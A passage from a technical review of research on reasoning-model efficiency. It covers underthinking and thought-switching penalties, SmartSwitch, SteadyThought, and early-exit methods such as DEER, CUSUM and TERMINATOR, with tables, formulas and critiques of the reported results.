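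Harder problems led to more thoughts, whereas the earlier finding was that QwQ writes fewer solutions to harder problems. These results are compatible because a thought, unlike a solution, doesn't have to contain an explicit answer. Together, they suggest that the model starts more approaches on hard problems and finishes fewer of them.

On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right answers and contained about five times as many switches between thoughts (418% more). In conventional models, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

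This doesn't prove that switching causes errors, because hard problems produce both more wrong answers and more switching. A model that doesn't understand a problem may also try many approaches because none of them works. Wang and colleagues raised this second explanation, so they checked whether the abandoned thoughts were any good.

### Could the abandoned thought have worked?

Two R1-Distill models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, assessed whether each thought could lead to the correct answer if carried through. Each model received the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and gave a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one model scored it 2. By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

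The researchers tested the judges on the final thoughts of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they approved about 18% of the incorrect thoughts. If each incorrect thought in a response has an independent 18% chance of being approved, the judges have a 70% chance of approving at least one out of six. Real errors are probably not independent, but the estimated share of wrong responses that contain a correct thought could still be much too high.

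Unlike QwQ, the judges also had the right answers, and the 32-billion-parameter judge solved 61% of the AIME 2024 problems on its own, compared with 38% for QwQ. QwQ may therefore have been unable to finish some thoughts that the judges could have finished.

Wang and colleagues then defined an underthinking score, averaged over the $N$ wrong responses:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{W_i}{T_i}$$

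$T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $W_i$ is the number after the first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, $W_i$ is set to 0, so the response scores zero, on the assumption that the model didn't understand the problem. In one example, QwQ wrote 7,681 tokens containing 25 thoughts. The first thought took 411 tokens and could have led to the answer, but the model moved on and finally guessed. The remaining 7,270 tokens give a score of 7,270/7,681, or 94.6%.

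More capable models didn't consistently have lower underthinking scores. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ on all three sets of questions, but its underthinking score was higher on the hardest MATH500 problems (65.4% against 58.2%) and on GPQA-Diamond (58.8% against 48.3%). R1's underthinking score was much lower on AIME 2024 (37.0% against 65.0%), although it gave only eight wrong answers there.

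### The thought-switching penalty

To reduce switching without retraining the model, Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of certain tokens during generation. The penalty applies to a set $\hat{V}$ of tokens that introduce a new thought, such as "alternatively". If the current thought began at position $\Psi$, the adjusted score of token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

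The strength $\alpha$ is the amount subtracted, and the duration $\beta$ is the number of positions the penalty lasts. Wang and colleagues chose a strength of 3 and a duration of 600. If a thought begins at position 1,000, the penalty applies through position 1,599. The count restarts when the model switches to a new thought.

Suppose that the model is 200 tokens into a thought and has only three possible next tokens:

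| Next token | Score | Probability | Score with penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 2.0 | 0.51 | −1.0 | 0.05 |
| "So" | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| "Then" | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

A penalty strength of 3 divides the odds of switching by about 20. This is milder than banning the words outright, because a model with a 99% chance of switching will still switch 83% of the time. A strength of 20 divides the odds by almost 500 million, which effectively bans switching while the penalty lasts.

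The researchers chose these settings using the AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Accuracy there ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% with no clear pattern. With the strength fixed at 3, it was 35.2% for a duration of 300, 39.8% for 600 and 37.1% for 700. They then tested QwQ-32B-Preview with 32 answers per question:

| Questions | Pass@1 without penalty | Pass@1 with penalty | Switching tokens without penalty | Switching tokens with penalty |
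|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |

Accuracy rose on all three sets, but a larger reduction in switching didn't always bring a larger gain. On GPQA-Diamond, the penalty removed about two-thirds of the switching tokens and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On AIME, it removed only 14% of them and accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

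The AIME underthinking score, averaged over all responses with right answers counted as zero, fell from 40.6% to 35.8% with the penalty. Most of this drop came from QwQ giving fewer wrong answers. Dividing each figure by the share of wrong answers gives an average of about 66% per wrong answer before the penalty and 64% after it, so QwQ still wasted nearly as much of its failed responses as before.

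Gains on AIME were smaller in stronger models. The same settings raised accuracy from 61.4% to 64.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Prompting R1 not to give up on ideas halfway didn't help, and its accuracy was 72.4%. Because wrong answers tend to be longer, another approach is to generate several responses and choose the shortest. With four QwQ responses, this gave 47.0% accuracy without the penalty and 50.3% with it.

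### When switching is the right decision

The penalty applies equally to every switch, whether the current thought is promising or hopeless. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are right to switch. They used logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24), where a program can check whether a solution is still reachable. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, a model that starts with 8 × 8 = 64 can no longer reach 24 and should switch, while one that starts with 8/3 should continue, because 8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24.

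In ARBOR, a language model converts each reasoning step into a standard form, and a program uses the steps to build a tree of results and open possibilities. In half of the steps where Qwen3-8B used a switching word, it abandoned a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. Penalizing those words would therefore suppress justified switches about as often as mistaken ones.

The same study casts doubt on how much premature switching harms accuracy. Responses in which the model abandoned a workable branch were about as likely to be wrong as other responses of the same length on the same task. The model often returned to the branch or found another route. The main harm was lost time, with the model spending a median of 21% of its tokens away from the branch. But comparing responses of equal length may hide some of the harm, because abandoning a workable branch can itself make a response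 longer.

Premature switching is also hard to identify reliably. Human reviewers agreed with only 32% of the cases that ARBOR flagged, and with 27% of those flagged by switching words alone. The rate of abandoned branches did not fall as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but the study covers only that family.

### SmartSwitch: returning to a dropped thought

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene only when the model abandons a promising thought. The method detects expressions such as "alternatively". When one appears, a process reward model (a separate model trained to rate reasoning steps) scores the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.7, the system deletes the start of the new thought, goes back to the end of the old one and inserts a prompt to explore it further. Otherwise the model continues with its new thought. The system can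 intervene up to three times per problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models and reported large gains:

| Model | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, SmartSwitch | AIME 2025, normal | AIME 2025, SmartSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 76.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
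| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

On AIME 2024, the switching penalty raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 31.3%. SmartSwitch also shortened the average response in four of the five models. Interrupting at every switch, regardless of the score, reduced the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing which switches to interrupt.

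The size of these gains is open to serious doubt, because they almost disappear when the threshold changes from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71. At either value, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 12 points worse than without SmartSwitch, and both 32-billion-parameter models also did worse than normal. A small change in the threshold should affect few decisions, so such a narrow peak looks more like chance than a real optimum.

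The results also depend on the reward model. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 36.7% with the chosen reward model, but reached only 21.1% to 24.8% with three others, including one about ten times larger.

Every SmartSwitch score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved out of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 responses per problem, but such averages would rarely all be whole numbers of problems. If each score came from a single run, its standard error would be 6 to 9 points, and many of the gains could be noise.

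### SteadyThought: training a model to finish

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself by creating pairs of continuations, one that finishes a thought and one that abandons it, and training the model to prefer the one that finishes.

It first finds the points where the model switches approaches. A boundary between two steps counts as a switch if the next step begins with a phrase such as "another approach", or if the entropy is high on both sides. The entropy test is meant to catch switches without such a phrase.

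The model then receives the question and the thought before the switch, and has to continue without words such as "wait", "but" or "however". If it reaches the right answer, the researchers use the new continuation as the preferred response and everything the model originally wrote after the switch as the rejected one. If it doesn't, they discard the thought. Only about 12% to 14% of thoughts produced a usable pair.

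This tests a thought more directly than asking a stronger model to judge it, because the same model has to finish the thought. Success still doesn't prove that the thought helped, since the model might have solved the problem from scratch.

Training minimizes the following loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred continuation, $y_l$ the rejected one and $|y|$ the length of a continuation in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma\right)$$

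Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to continuation $y$ after the question and the thought, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely per token than the rejected one. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin training aims for, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the duration of the switching penalty) controls how strongly the difference counts. Dividing by length matters because the preferred continuations are usually much shorter.

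Peng and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on MATH500, AIME 2024, school-level mathematics and programming. They also tested the switching penalty:

| Model | Average tokens, before and after training | Average accuracy, before and after training | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, switching penalty | AIME 2024, SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,682 → 4,680 | 55.4% → 57.3% | 27.5% | 30.4% | 30.8% |
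| Qwen3-8B | 6,122 → 4,011 | 80.2% → 84.2% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5,001 → 4,036 | 79.7% → 82.0% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,681 → 4,520 | 84.9% → 87.8% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

SteadyThought's token savings are large and consistent, but its accuracy gains are less certain. The AIME results average eight runs on 30 problems, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B's average comes from programming, where its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. The switching penalty raised accuracy on the same problems to 81.1%, so much of that gain is not specific to SteadyThought. The penalty changed average length by no more than 1.3% in any of the four models.

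Training a model to persist could make it continue with wrong ideas. To test this, the researchers collected wrong first thoughts and made models continue from them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 20.3% of cases after training, compared with 13.2% before. For Qwen3-8B, the figure rose from 23.5% to 26.6%. Both models also used about 30% fewer tokens. The training therefore didn't seem to impair their ability to abandon a wrong idea.

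### The same behaviour under opposite names

SteadyThought is meant to reduce underthinking, but its clearest effect is to shorten responses, which most researchers would describe as reducing overthinking. The literature uses the two words inconsistently. Hu and colleagues list producing many candidate solutions without sufficiently exploring the promising ones as a pattern of overthinking, but Wang and colleagues describe underthinking in almost the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "underthinking" for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing. ARBOR's categories class continuing to search after finding a complete correct solution as underthinking.

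The conflict over what underthinking means matters most for ReBalance, Li and colleagues' method for steering a model by its confidence. They cite *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* when they introduce underthinking, but use the word to mean committing too early and count frequent switching between ideas as overthinking.

For example, a model might be asked to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, because six numbers are divisible by both.

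| Step | What the model writes | Stepwise confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but some numbers are in both groups. | 0.93 |
| 2 | Alternatively, I could list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10. That would take too long. | 0.70 |
| 3 | Going back to the two groups, 33 + 20 = 53. | 0.97 |
| 4 | That gives a total of 53. | 0.97 |

At step 2, the model drops a good idea just before subtracting the overlap. Wang and colleagues would call this underthinking, but under ReBalance, the fall in confidence and the high variance indicate overthinking. The remedies are still similar, because the penalty makes the word "alternatively" less likely and ReBalance pushes the model to commit to a path.

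By step 4, the model has settled on a wrong answer with high, steady confidence. ReBalance would treat this as underthinking and encourage the model to explore. The switching penalty is still active because the last switch was fewer than 600 tokens ago, so it would instead make the model less likely to write "alternatively" and try a method that would reveal the mistake.

Both descriptions can be right, because a response can be too long overall and too shallow in each part. QwQ's 25 thoughts averaged only about 300 tokens each, yet the whole response was almost 19 times as long as the first thought, which could have led to the answer. The underthinking score looks only at wrong responses and measures the share of tokens written after a promising thought. Outcome efficiency similarly measures the share written before a correct answer.

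The two approaches differ on what a model should do next only when it is committing to an idea too early. When it is switching ideas often, both encourage it to persist, so both can keep it working on a bad idea. A fall in confidence might mean that the model is abandoning a good idea, but it might also mean that it has detected that its current idea won't work.

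## Stopping when the answer looks settled

Because a fall in confidence during reasoning is so ambiguous, early exit methods use a simpler signal, the model's confidence in a trial answer. They interrupt the model, have it give an answer, and end the chain of thought if its confidence in that answer is high enough. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, one of the best-known of these methods.

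They first cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning on AIME problems at different points. About 75% of the problems had a stopping point that led to the right answer, and 37% had one in the first half of the chain. The model solved a few of the problems only when it stopped early.

### How DEER works

DEER needs no training. It repeats four steps:

1. The model reasons as usual until it writes "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
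2. DEER replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. DEER takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average is above 0.95, DEER inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and the model writes its final response. Otherwise DEER deletes the trial answer and the model continues from "Wait".

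For a trial answer of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_v \, p(v \mid \text{question, reasoning so far, answer before token } t)$$

This differs from stepwise confidence in two ways. It is an ordinary average, and it covers only the trial answer, not the reasoning.

Take the earlier problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 (the answer is 47), and suppose that each digit is one token:

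| Reasoning before the pause | Trial answer | Highest probabilities | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 53 | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.82 | Continue |
| Some numbers are in both groups | 48 | 0.93, 0.61 | 0.77 | Continue |
| Six numbers are in both, so subtract 6 | 47 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 | Stop |

If the model had been 98% confident in 53 at the first pause, DEER would have stopped there with the wrong answer.

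On MATH500, Yang and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model similar results, but a threshold of 0.9 shortened the text only slightly more and made accuracy much lower. When DEER paused at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the reasoning was only 31% shorter than normal instead of 43%. "Alternatively" is rarer, so the model had usually developed an idea further before each trial answer.

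Averaging also causes problems with long answers. Yang and colleagues saw this in programming tasks, where much of the code is predictable. If a program has 92 tokens with a probability of 1 and 8 crucial tokens with a probability of 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.96, which is high enough to stop. The geometric mean is 0.946, just below the threshold.

### The original results and a rerun

In the first tests, DEER shortened the reasoning of all four R1-Distill-Qwen models and raised their average accuracy on MATH500, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2024 and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems from 2023:

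| R1-Distill-Qwen model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, DEER | Length in words, normal | Length in words, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 34.1% | 36.9% | 3,457 | 2,389 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 57.6% | 2,871 | 2,024 |
| 14 billion parameters | 67.6% | 69.3% | 3,850 | 2,180 |
| 32 billion parameters | 70.5% | 74.6% | 3,785 | 2,398 |

Each model gave one answer per question, and the averages weight the four sets equally. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40, so a few answers could account for much of the gain. In the ICLR version, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks. Average length fell by between 19.1% and 80.1%, and accuracy rose by between 0.3% and 5.0%.

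Li and colleagues got different results when they ran DEER as a competitor to ReBalance. These are their figures for MATH500:

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, normal | Tokens, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.6% | 67.0% | 4,516 | 2,251 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8% | 87.8% | 3,699 | 2,367 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 93.0% | 4,470 | 2,825 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 4,535 | 3,179 |

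In the rerun, DEER halved the number of tokens the smallest model used on MATH500, but the model solved 63 fewer of the 500 problems. In the original test, DEER had raised the same model's accuracy from 68.4% to 73.2%. About two-thirds of the gap between these two effects comes from the model's accuracy without DEER, which was 11 points higher in the rerun.

The original test may have made normal reasoning look worse than it was. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding and limited responses to 16,384 tokens. In one of their examples, the model without DEER got stuck in a loop of checking and never answered. Early exit lets the model answer in such cases, but it would be unnecessary there if the decoding method avoided the loop.

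The good result for QwQ-32B also needs a qualification, because the model often keeps reasoning after DEER tries to stop it. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that in 40.4% of its MATH500 responses, QwQ closed its reasoning again after DEER had already closed it. The text between the two markers often contained "Wait" and other signs of continued reasoning. In these cases, the response after DEER's exit was typically about nine times as long as in the others. QwQ may therefore have kept its accuracy partly because it continued reasoning.

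This happened in only 1.0% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4% from Qwen3-14B. The Qwen3-14B results are therefore better evidence that DEER can shorten a larger model's reasoning on MATH500 with little loss of accuracy. The rate was 19.8% for the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, so size alone does not explain whether a model stops reasoning at the marker. In that model, the problem was more common when DEER removed more of the reasoning, and it never occurred when the model ended its reasoning on its own.

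### What a trial answer measures

A model asked for a trial answer has to write something even if it has not reached a conclusion. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested how much trial answers depend on the prompt by asking for an answer in two different wordings at the same point in the same chain. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% in the final third. Many early trial answers therefore reflect the prompt's wording rather than a conclusion, which is also a reason for caution about studies that use them to measure overthinking.

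Repeating the request for a trial answer doesn't reliably show when a chain can stop. In 1,500 chains that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for MATH500, Mo and colleagues found the first point at which three successive trial answers agreed, with no sign of hesitation. The agreed answer was right only 50.5% of the time, while the finished chains were right 90.7% of the time. Successive trial answers from one chain depend on almost the same text, so they tend to repeat the same mistake. Agreement between separate chains is useful evidence because each chain can make different mistakes.

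Confidence works better than agreement as a signal for stopping. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met their standards for both accuracy and token savings, but DEER, which uses confidence, did. When both methods saved 28% of tokens, DEER lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best agreement rule lost 6.0. At 33%, the losses were 2.0 and 8.3 points. The savings account for the tokens used on trial answers. These results come from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems.

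*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) gives a reason for the difference. It measures trial-answer confidence before each "Wait" in 480 chains that a Nemotron model wrote for AIME problems. Further reasoning improved the answer most when confidence was low and improved it little on average when confidence was high. But even when the average improvement is small, the model may be confident, wrong and about to correct itself in some chains.

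### Why a stop rule cannot repair premature commitment

At each pause, DEER can only end the reasoning or let it continue unchanged. If confidence in a wrong answer is high, DEER makes the mistake final. If confidence is low, DEER lets the reasoning continue but doesn't direct it to a better approach. If the model ends its reasoning too soon on its own, DEER has no later pause at which to act.

Even a perfect stop rule can only choose among the trial answers along the chain that the model would have written anyway. In the counting example, a model might settle on 53 and finish without noticing that some numbers are in both groups. The correct answer, 47, never appears as a trial answer, so no threshold can recover it. The model would need more or different reasoning to fix the mistake.

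A stop rule can also cause premature commitment in a run that would have recovered. Mo and colleagues examined a rule that stops the model once 12 trial answers in a row agree. It stopped 216 times at an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the model would have gone on to replace a wrong answer with the right one. In 16, it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other 45, both answers were wrong.

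Another weakness of DEER is that it doesn't stop a model that is wrong and stays unsure. Confidence never reaches the threshold, so the model keeps reasoning until it stops by itself or runs out of tokens. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that wrong chains averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for right ones. Trial-answer confidence also tended to rise in the wrong chains, so high confidence late in a chain is weaker evidence that the answer is right than high confidence early on.

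Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore adds a rule for giving up. If $c_i$ is the confidence in the trial answer at step $i$, the step counts as unstable when

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 projects to 0.50, so the step counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 projects to 0.70 and does not. CoDE-Stop adds up the unstable steps, gives earlier ones more weight, and ends the reasoning when the total passes a limit. It also stops when confidence is high, as DEER does. Together, the two rules cut total tokens by 25% to 50% compared with full reasoning. Stopping on instability shortens a failed attempt, but the answer is usually still wrong.

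### Detecting a lasting fall in entropy

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also use the history of the chain, but they look for the moment when the model becomes confident and stays so. They collect a trial answer after every step and average the entropy over its tokens. In their account, a chain begins in an "uncertainty region", where entropy is high and fewer than 20% of trial answers are right, then moves abruptly into a "confidence region", where entropy is low and more than 60% are right.

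The change occurred about a third of the way through on easy problems and slightly past the middle on hard ones. It looks abrupt partly because of the analysis. To draw the average curve, Xu and colleagues aligned the chains where each one's entropy fell most sharply. Any noisy series has a sharpest fall, so this method would produce a sudden drop even if there were no lasting change. The jump in accuracy is better evidence, because they did not use accuracy to align the chains.

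To detect the change during generation, they use a statistical method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It needs two distributions of entropy: $f_0$ for the uncertainty region and $f_1$ for the confidence region. Xu and colleagues estimated both from 100 chains. Each new entropy reading $H_i$ changes a running score:

$$Z_i = \log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}, \qquad S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + Z_i)$$

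$Z_i$ is positive if the reading is more typical of the confidence region and negative if it is more typical of the uncertainty region. The score starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The reasoning ends when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

A simplified example shows why a single low entropy reading can be misleading. Suppose entropy is low in 20% of steps in the uncertainty region and in 80% of steps in the confidence region. In the uncertainty region, a method that stops at the first low reading would stop after five steps on average, and would have a 99% chance of stopping within 20 steps.

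With CUSUM, each low reading adds the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39, and each high reading subtracts the same amount. If the threshold is 4, the score might develop as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Score | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

The isolated low reading at step 1 has no lasting effect, and CUSUM stops only at step 5. In this example, CUSUM would run for 135 steps on average before stopping by mistake in a chain that remained uncertain, but it would need only four or five steps to detect that the model had entered the confidence region.

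In a chain that never enters the confidence region, the average number of steps before a false alarm is provably at least $e^h$, or about 55 for a threshold of $h = 4$. The proof assumes that the two distributions are correct and that the readings within each region are independent. In practice, trial answers share most of the preceding text, so low readings can come in runs. If one misleading low reading was usually followed by two more, the method in the example would stop almost as easily as one based on a single reading.

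Xu and colleagues cite a theorem showing that CUSUM methods can still identify a change when readings depend on each other, but this is a weaker property than the limit on false alarms. The guarantee also concerns entropy rather than whether the answer is correct. A model that is highly confident in a wrong answer is in the confidence region, so stopping there does not count as a false alarm.

They tested the method on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, with 16 runs per AIME problem and four per GPQA question. The table gives averages over the three sets:

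| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, CUSUM | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, DEER | Tokens, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.0% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 12,169 | 10,377 | 10,281 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.3% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 17,078 | 16,354 | 16,119 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7% | 67.1% | 71.5% | 12,196 | 10,944 | 10,838 |

CUSUM kept more accuracy than DEER in every model and used slightly fewer tokens. But compared with full reasoning, it lost an average of 1.3 points of accuracy and saved only about a tenth of the tokens, far less than an ideal early exit could save. DEER lost 6.6 points in Qwen3-14B, so its good result on MATH500 does not carry over to harder questions.

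### TERMINATOR: learning where the answer first appears

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, train a classifier to recognize good exit points instead of setting a rule by hand. Their target is the point in the chain where the model first derives its final answer. They can find this point only after the chain is complete, so they call the chain's length up to there "hindsight-optimal".

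To create training data, they used a reasoning model to extract the final answer from each response, find where it first appears as the answer in the chain, and check the result. They labelled every token before that point 0 and every token from that point on 1. Simple text matching produced too many false positives, since a number like 12 can appear in a calculation long before it becomes the answer.

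The classifier is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small prediction unit added. It reads the final-layer hidden states and makes a prediction at every token. When most of the latest ten predictions are 1, TERMINATOR ends the reasoning. It does not need the word "Wait" to appear, and it does not need to collect trial answers. Across MATH500, AIME 2025, GPQA and the programming benchmark HumanEval, TERMINATOR shortened reasoning by an average of 14% to 55%. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method achieved both shorter reasoning and higher accuracy.

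Nagle and colleagues also checked whether token confidence could mark the exit point directly. They computed the top-20 version of self-certainty on 3,200 chains and aligned the chains at the point where the answer first appeared. The average spiked sharply at that point and showed no consistent pattern elsewhere, but the spike was hard to see in a single chain.

Averaging explains the difference, because it shrinks the other fluctuations in 3,200 chains by a factor of about 57, the square root of 3,200, if they are unrelated to the answer's position. A spike only a tenth as large as the usual fluctuations would then stand out. But aligning the chains requires knowing where the answer appears, which is what an early exit method has to find out. The spike may also arise simply because the answer is easy to predict from the calculation before it. This is a reason for caution about methods that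 rely on the confidence of the reasoning text, such as ReBalance, although ReBalance averages over whole steps and looks for different patterns.

TERMINATOR is also limited by its training target, which is the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. If the model would have finished with 53, the ideal exit is the first appearance of 53. The classifier therefore learns to remove wasted reasoning, but not to recognize mistakes.

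Stopping rules may also work less well on new kinds of questions. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) calibrated learned rules and fixed token budgets to lose no more than a chosen share of the answers that full reasoning gets right. When they applied them to a different task, the loss exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating with data from the new task brought losses back within the limit. Nagle and colleagues designed TERMINATOR to avoid thresholds fitted to each dataset, which removes one source of this problem, but the classifier may still work less well on new tasks.

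### Reading the answer from hidden states

A model's hidden states can reveal its final answer well before the text does. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. Both are much larger than the models in most early exit research. The study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests general and academic knowledge, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

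At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the hidden states of all tokens so far and gave a probability for each option.
- A prompt forced the model to choose an option immediately, as in a trial answer.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and reported which answer the model had indicated, if any.

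The probe learned which tokens to give more weight. Simpler probes that read only one token did little better than chance, so information about the answer seems to be spread across the chain.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning "performative" because the model writes as if it were still deciding when its answer is already predictable. The word describes a mismatch between hidden states and text, and does not imply an intention to mislead. In one example, the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question and then went through all four options three times.

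On GPQA, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. This is "genuine" reasoning, in which the text develops along with the answer. The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose, where a value near zero means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of GPT-OSS's reasoning on harder questions was performative too.

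How early a probe can predict a model's answer depends on how difficult the question is for that model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer early, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model apparently had to work out answers that the large one could recall. Results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the change with size was not steady.

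Boppana and colleagues then used the probe for early exit. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. At that rate, a model that was originally right 90% of the time would fall to about 87%. They trained the probe on MMLU, and its confidence remained well calibrated on GPQA. But the probe only has to choose among four options, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work for open-ended answers.

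These results limit what any method can learn from the text alone. On an easy question, the model may seem from its wording to be still exploring, even though its answer has been predictable from the start. The token probabilities then reflect how the explanation will continue, and may carry little information about whether the answer will change. On a hard question, the text is a better guide because the model uses it to reach the answer.

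Words of hesitation still carry some information. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were less than half as common per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. They tended to follow a change in some comparisons and precede one in others, depending on the model, the questions and the settings of the analysis. Hesitation may therefore reflect the whole response more than the step where it occurs.

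DEER's trial answers do not depend on the conclusions the model has stated, but DEER collects them only when the model writes "Wait". If the model writes it less often in confident chains, DEER may have the fewest chances to stop when further reasoning is least useful. A hidden-state probe can be used at any token, but it requires access to the model's activations.

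## Whether stepwise confidence tracks the two failures, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Most early exit methods examine a trial answer, but ReBalance measures the model's confidence in its reasoning text. It assumes that low, unstable confidence accompanies overthinking and high, steady confidence accompanies premature commitment. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B.

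### Replacing the correct answer with confidence

ReBalance can't use the formal definition based on the stability index $s^\star$, the step from which the trial answer stays correct. That definition requires the correct answer and classifies whole chains, whereas ReBalance has to act at each step. Li and colleagues therefore sort steps by their confidence $c_s$ and variance $v_s$:

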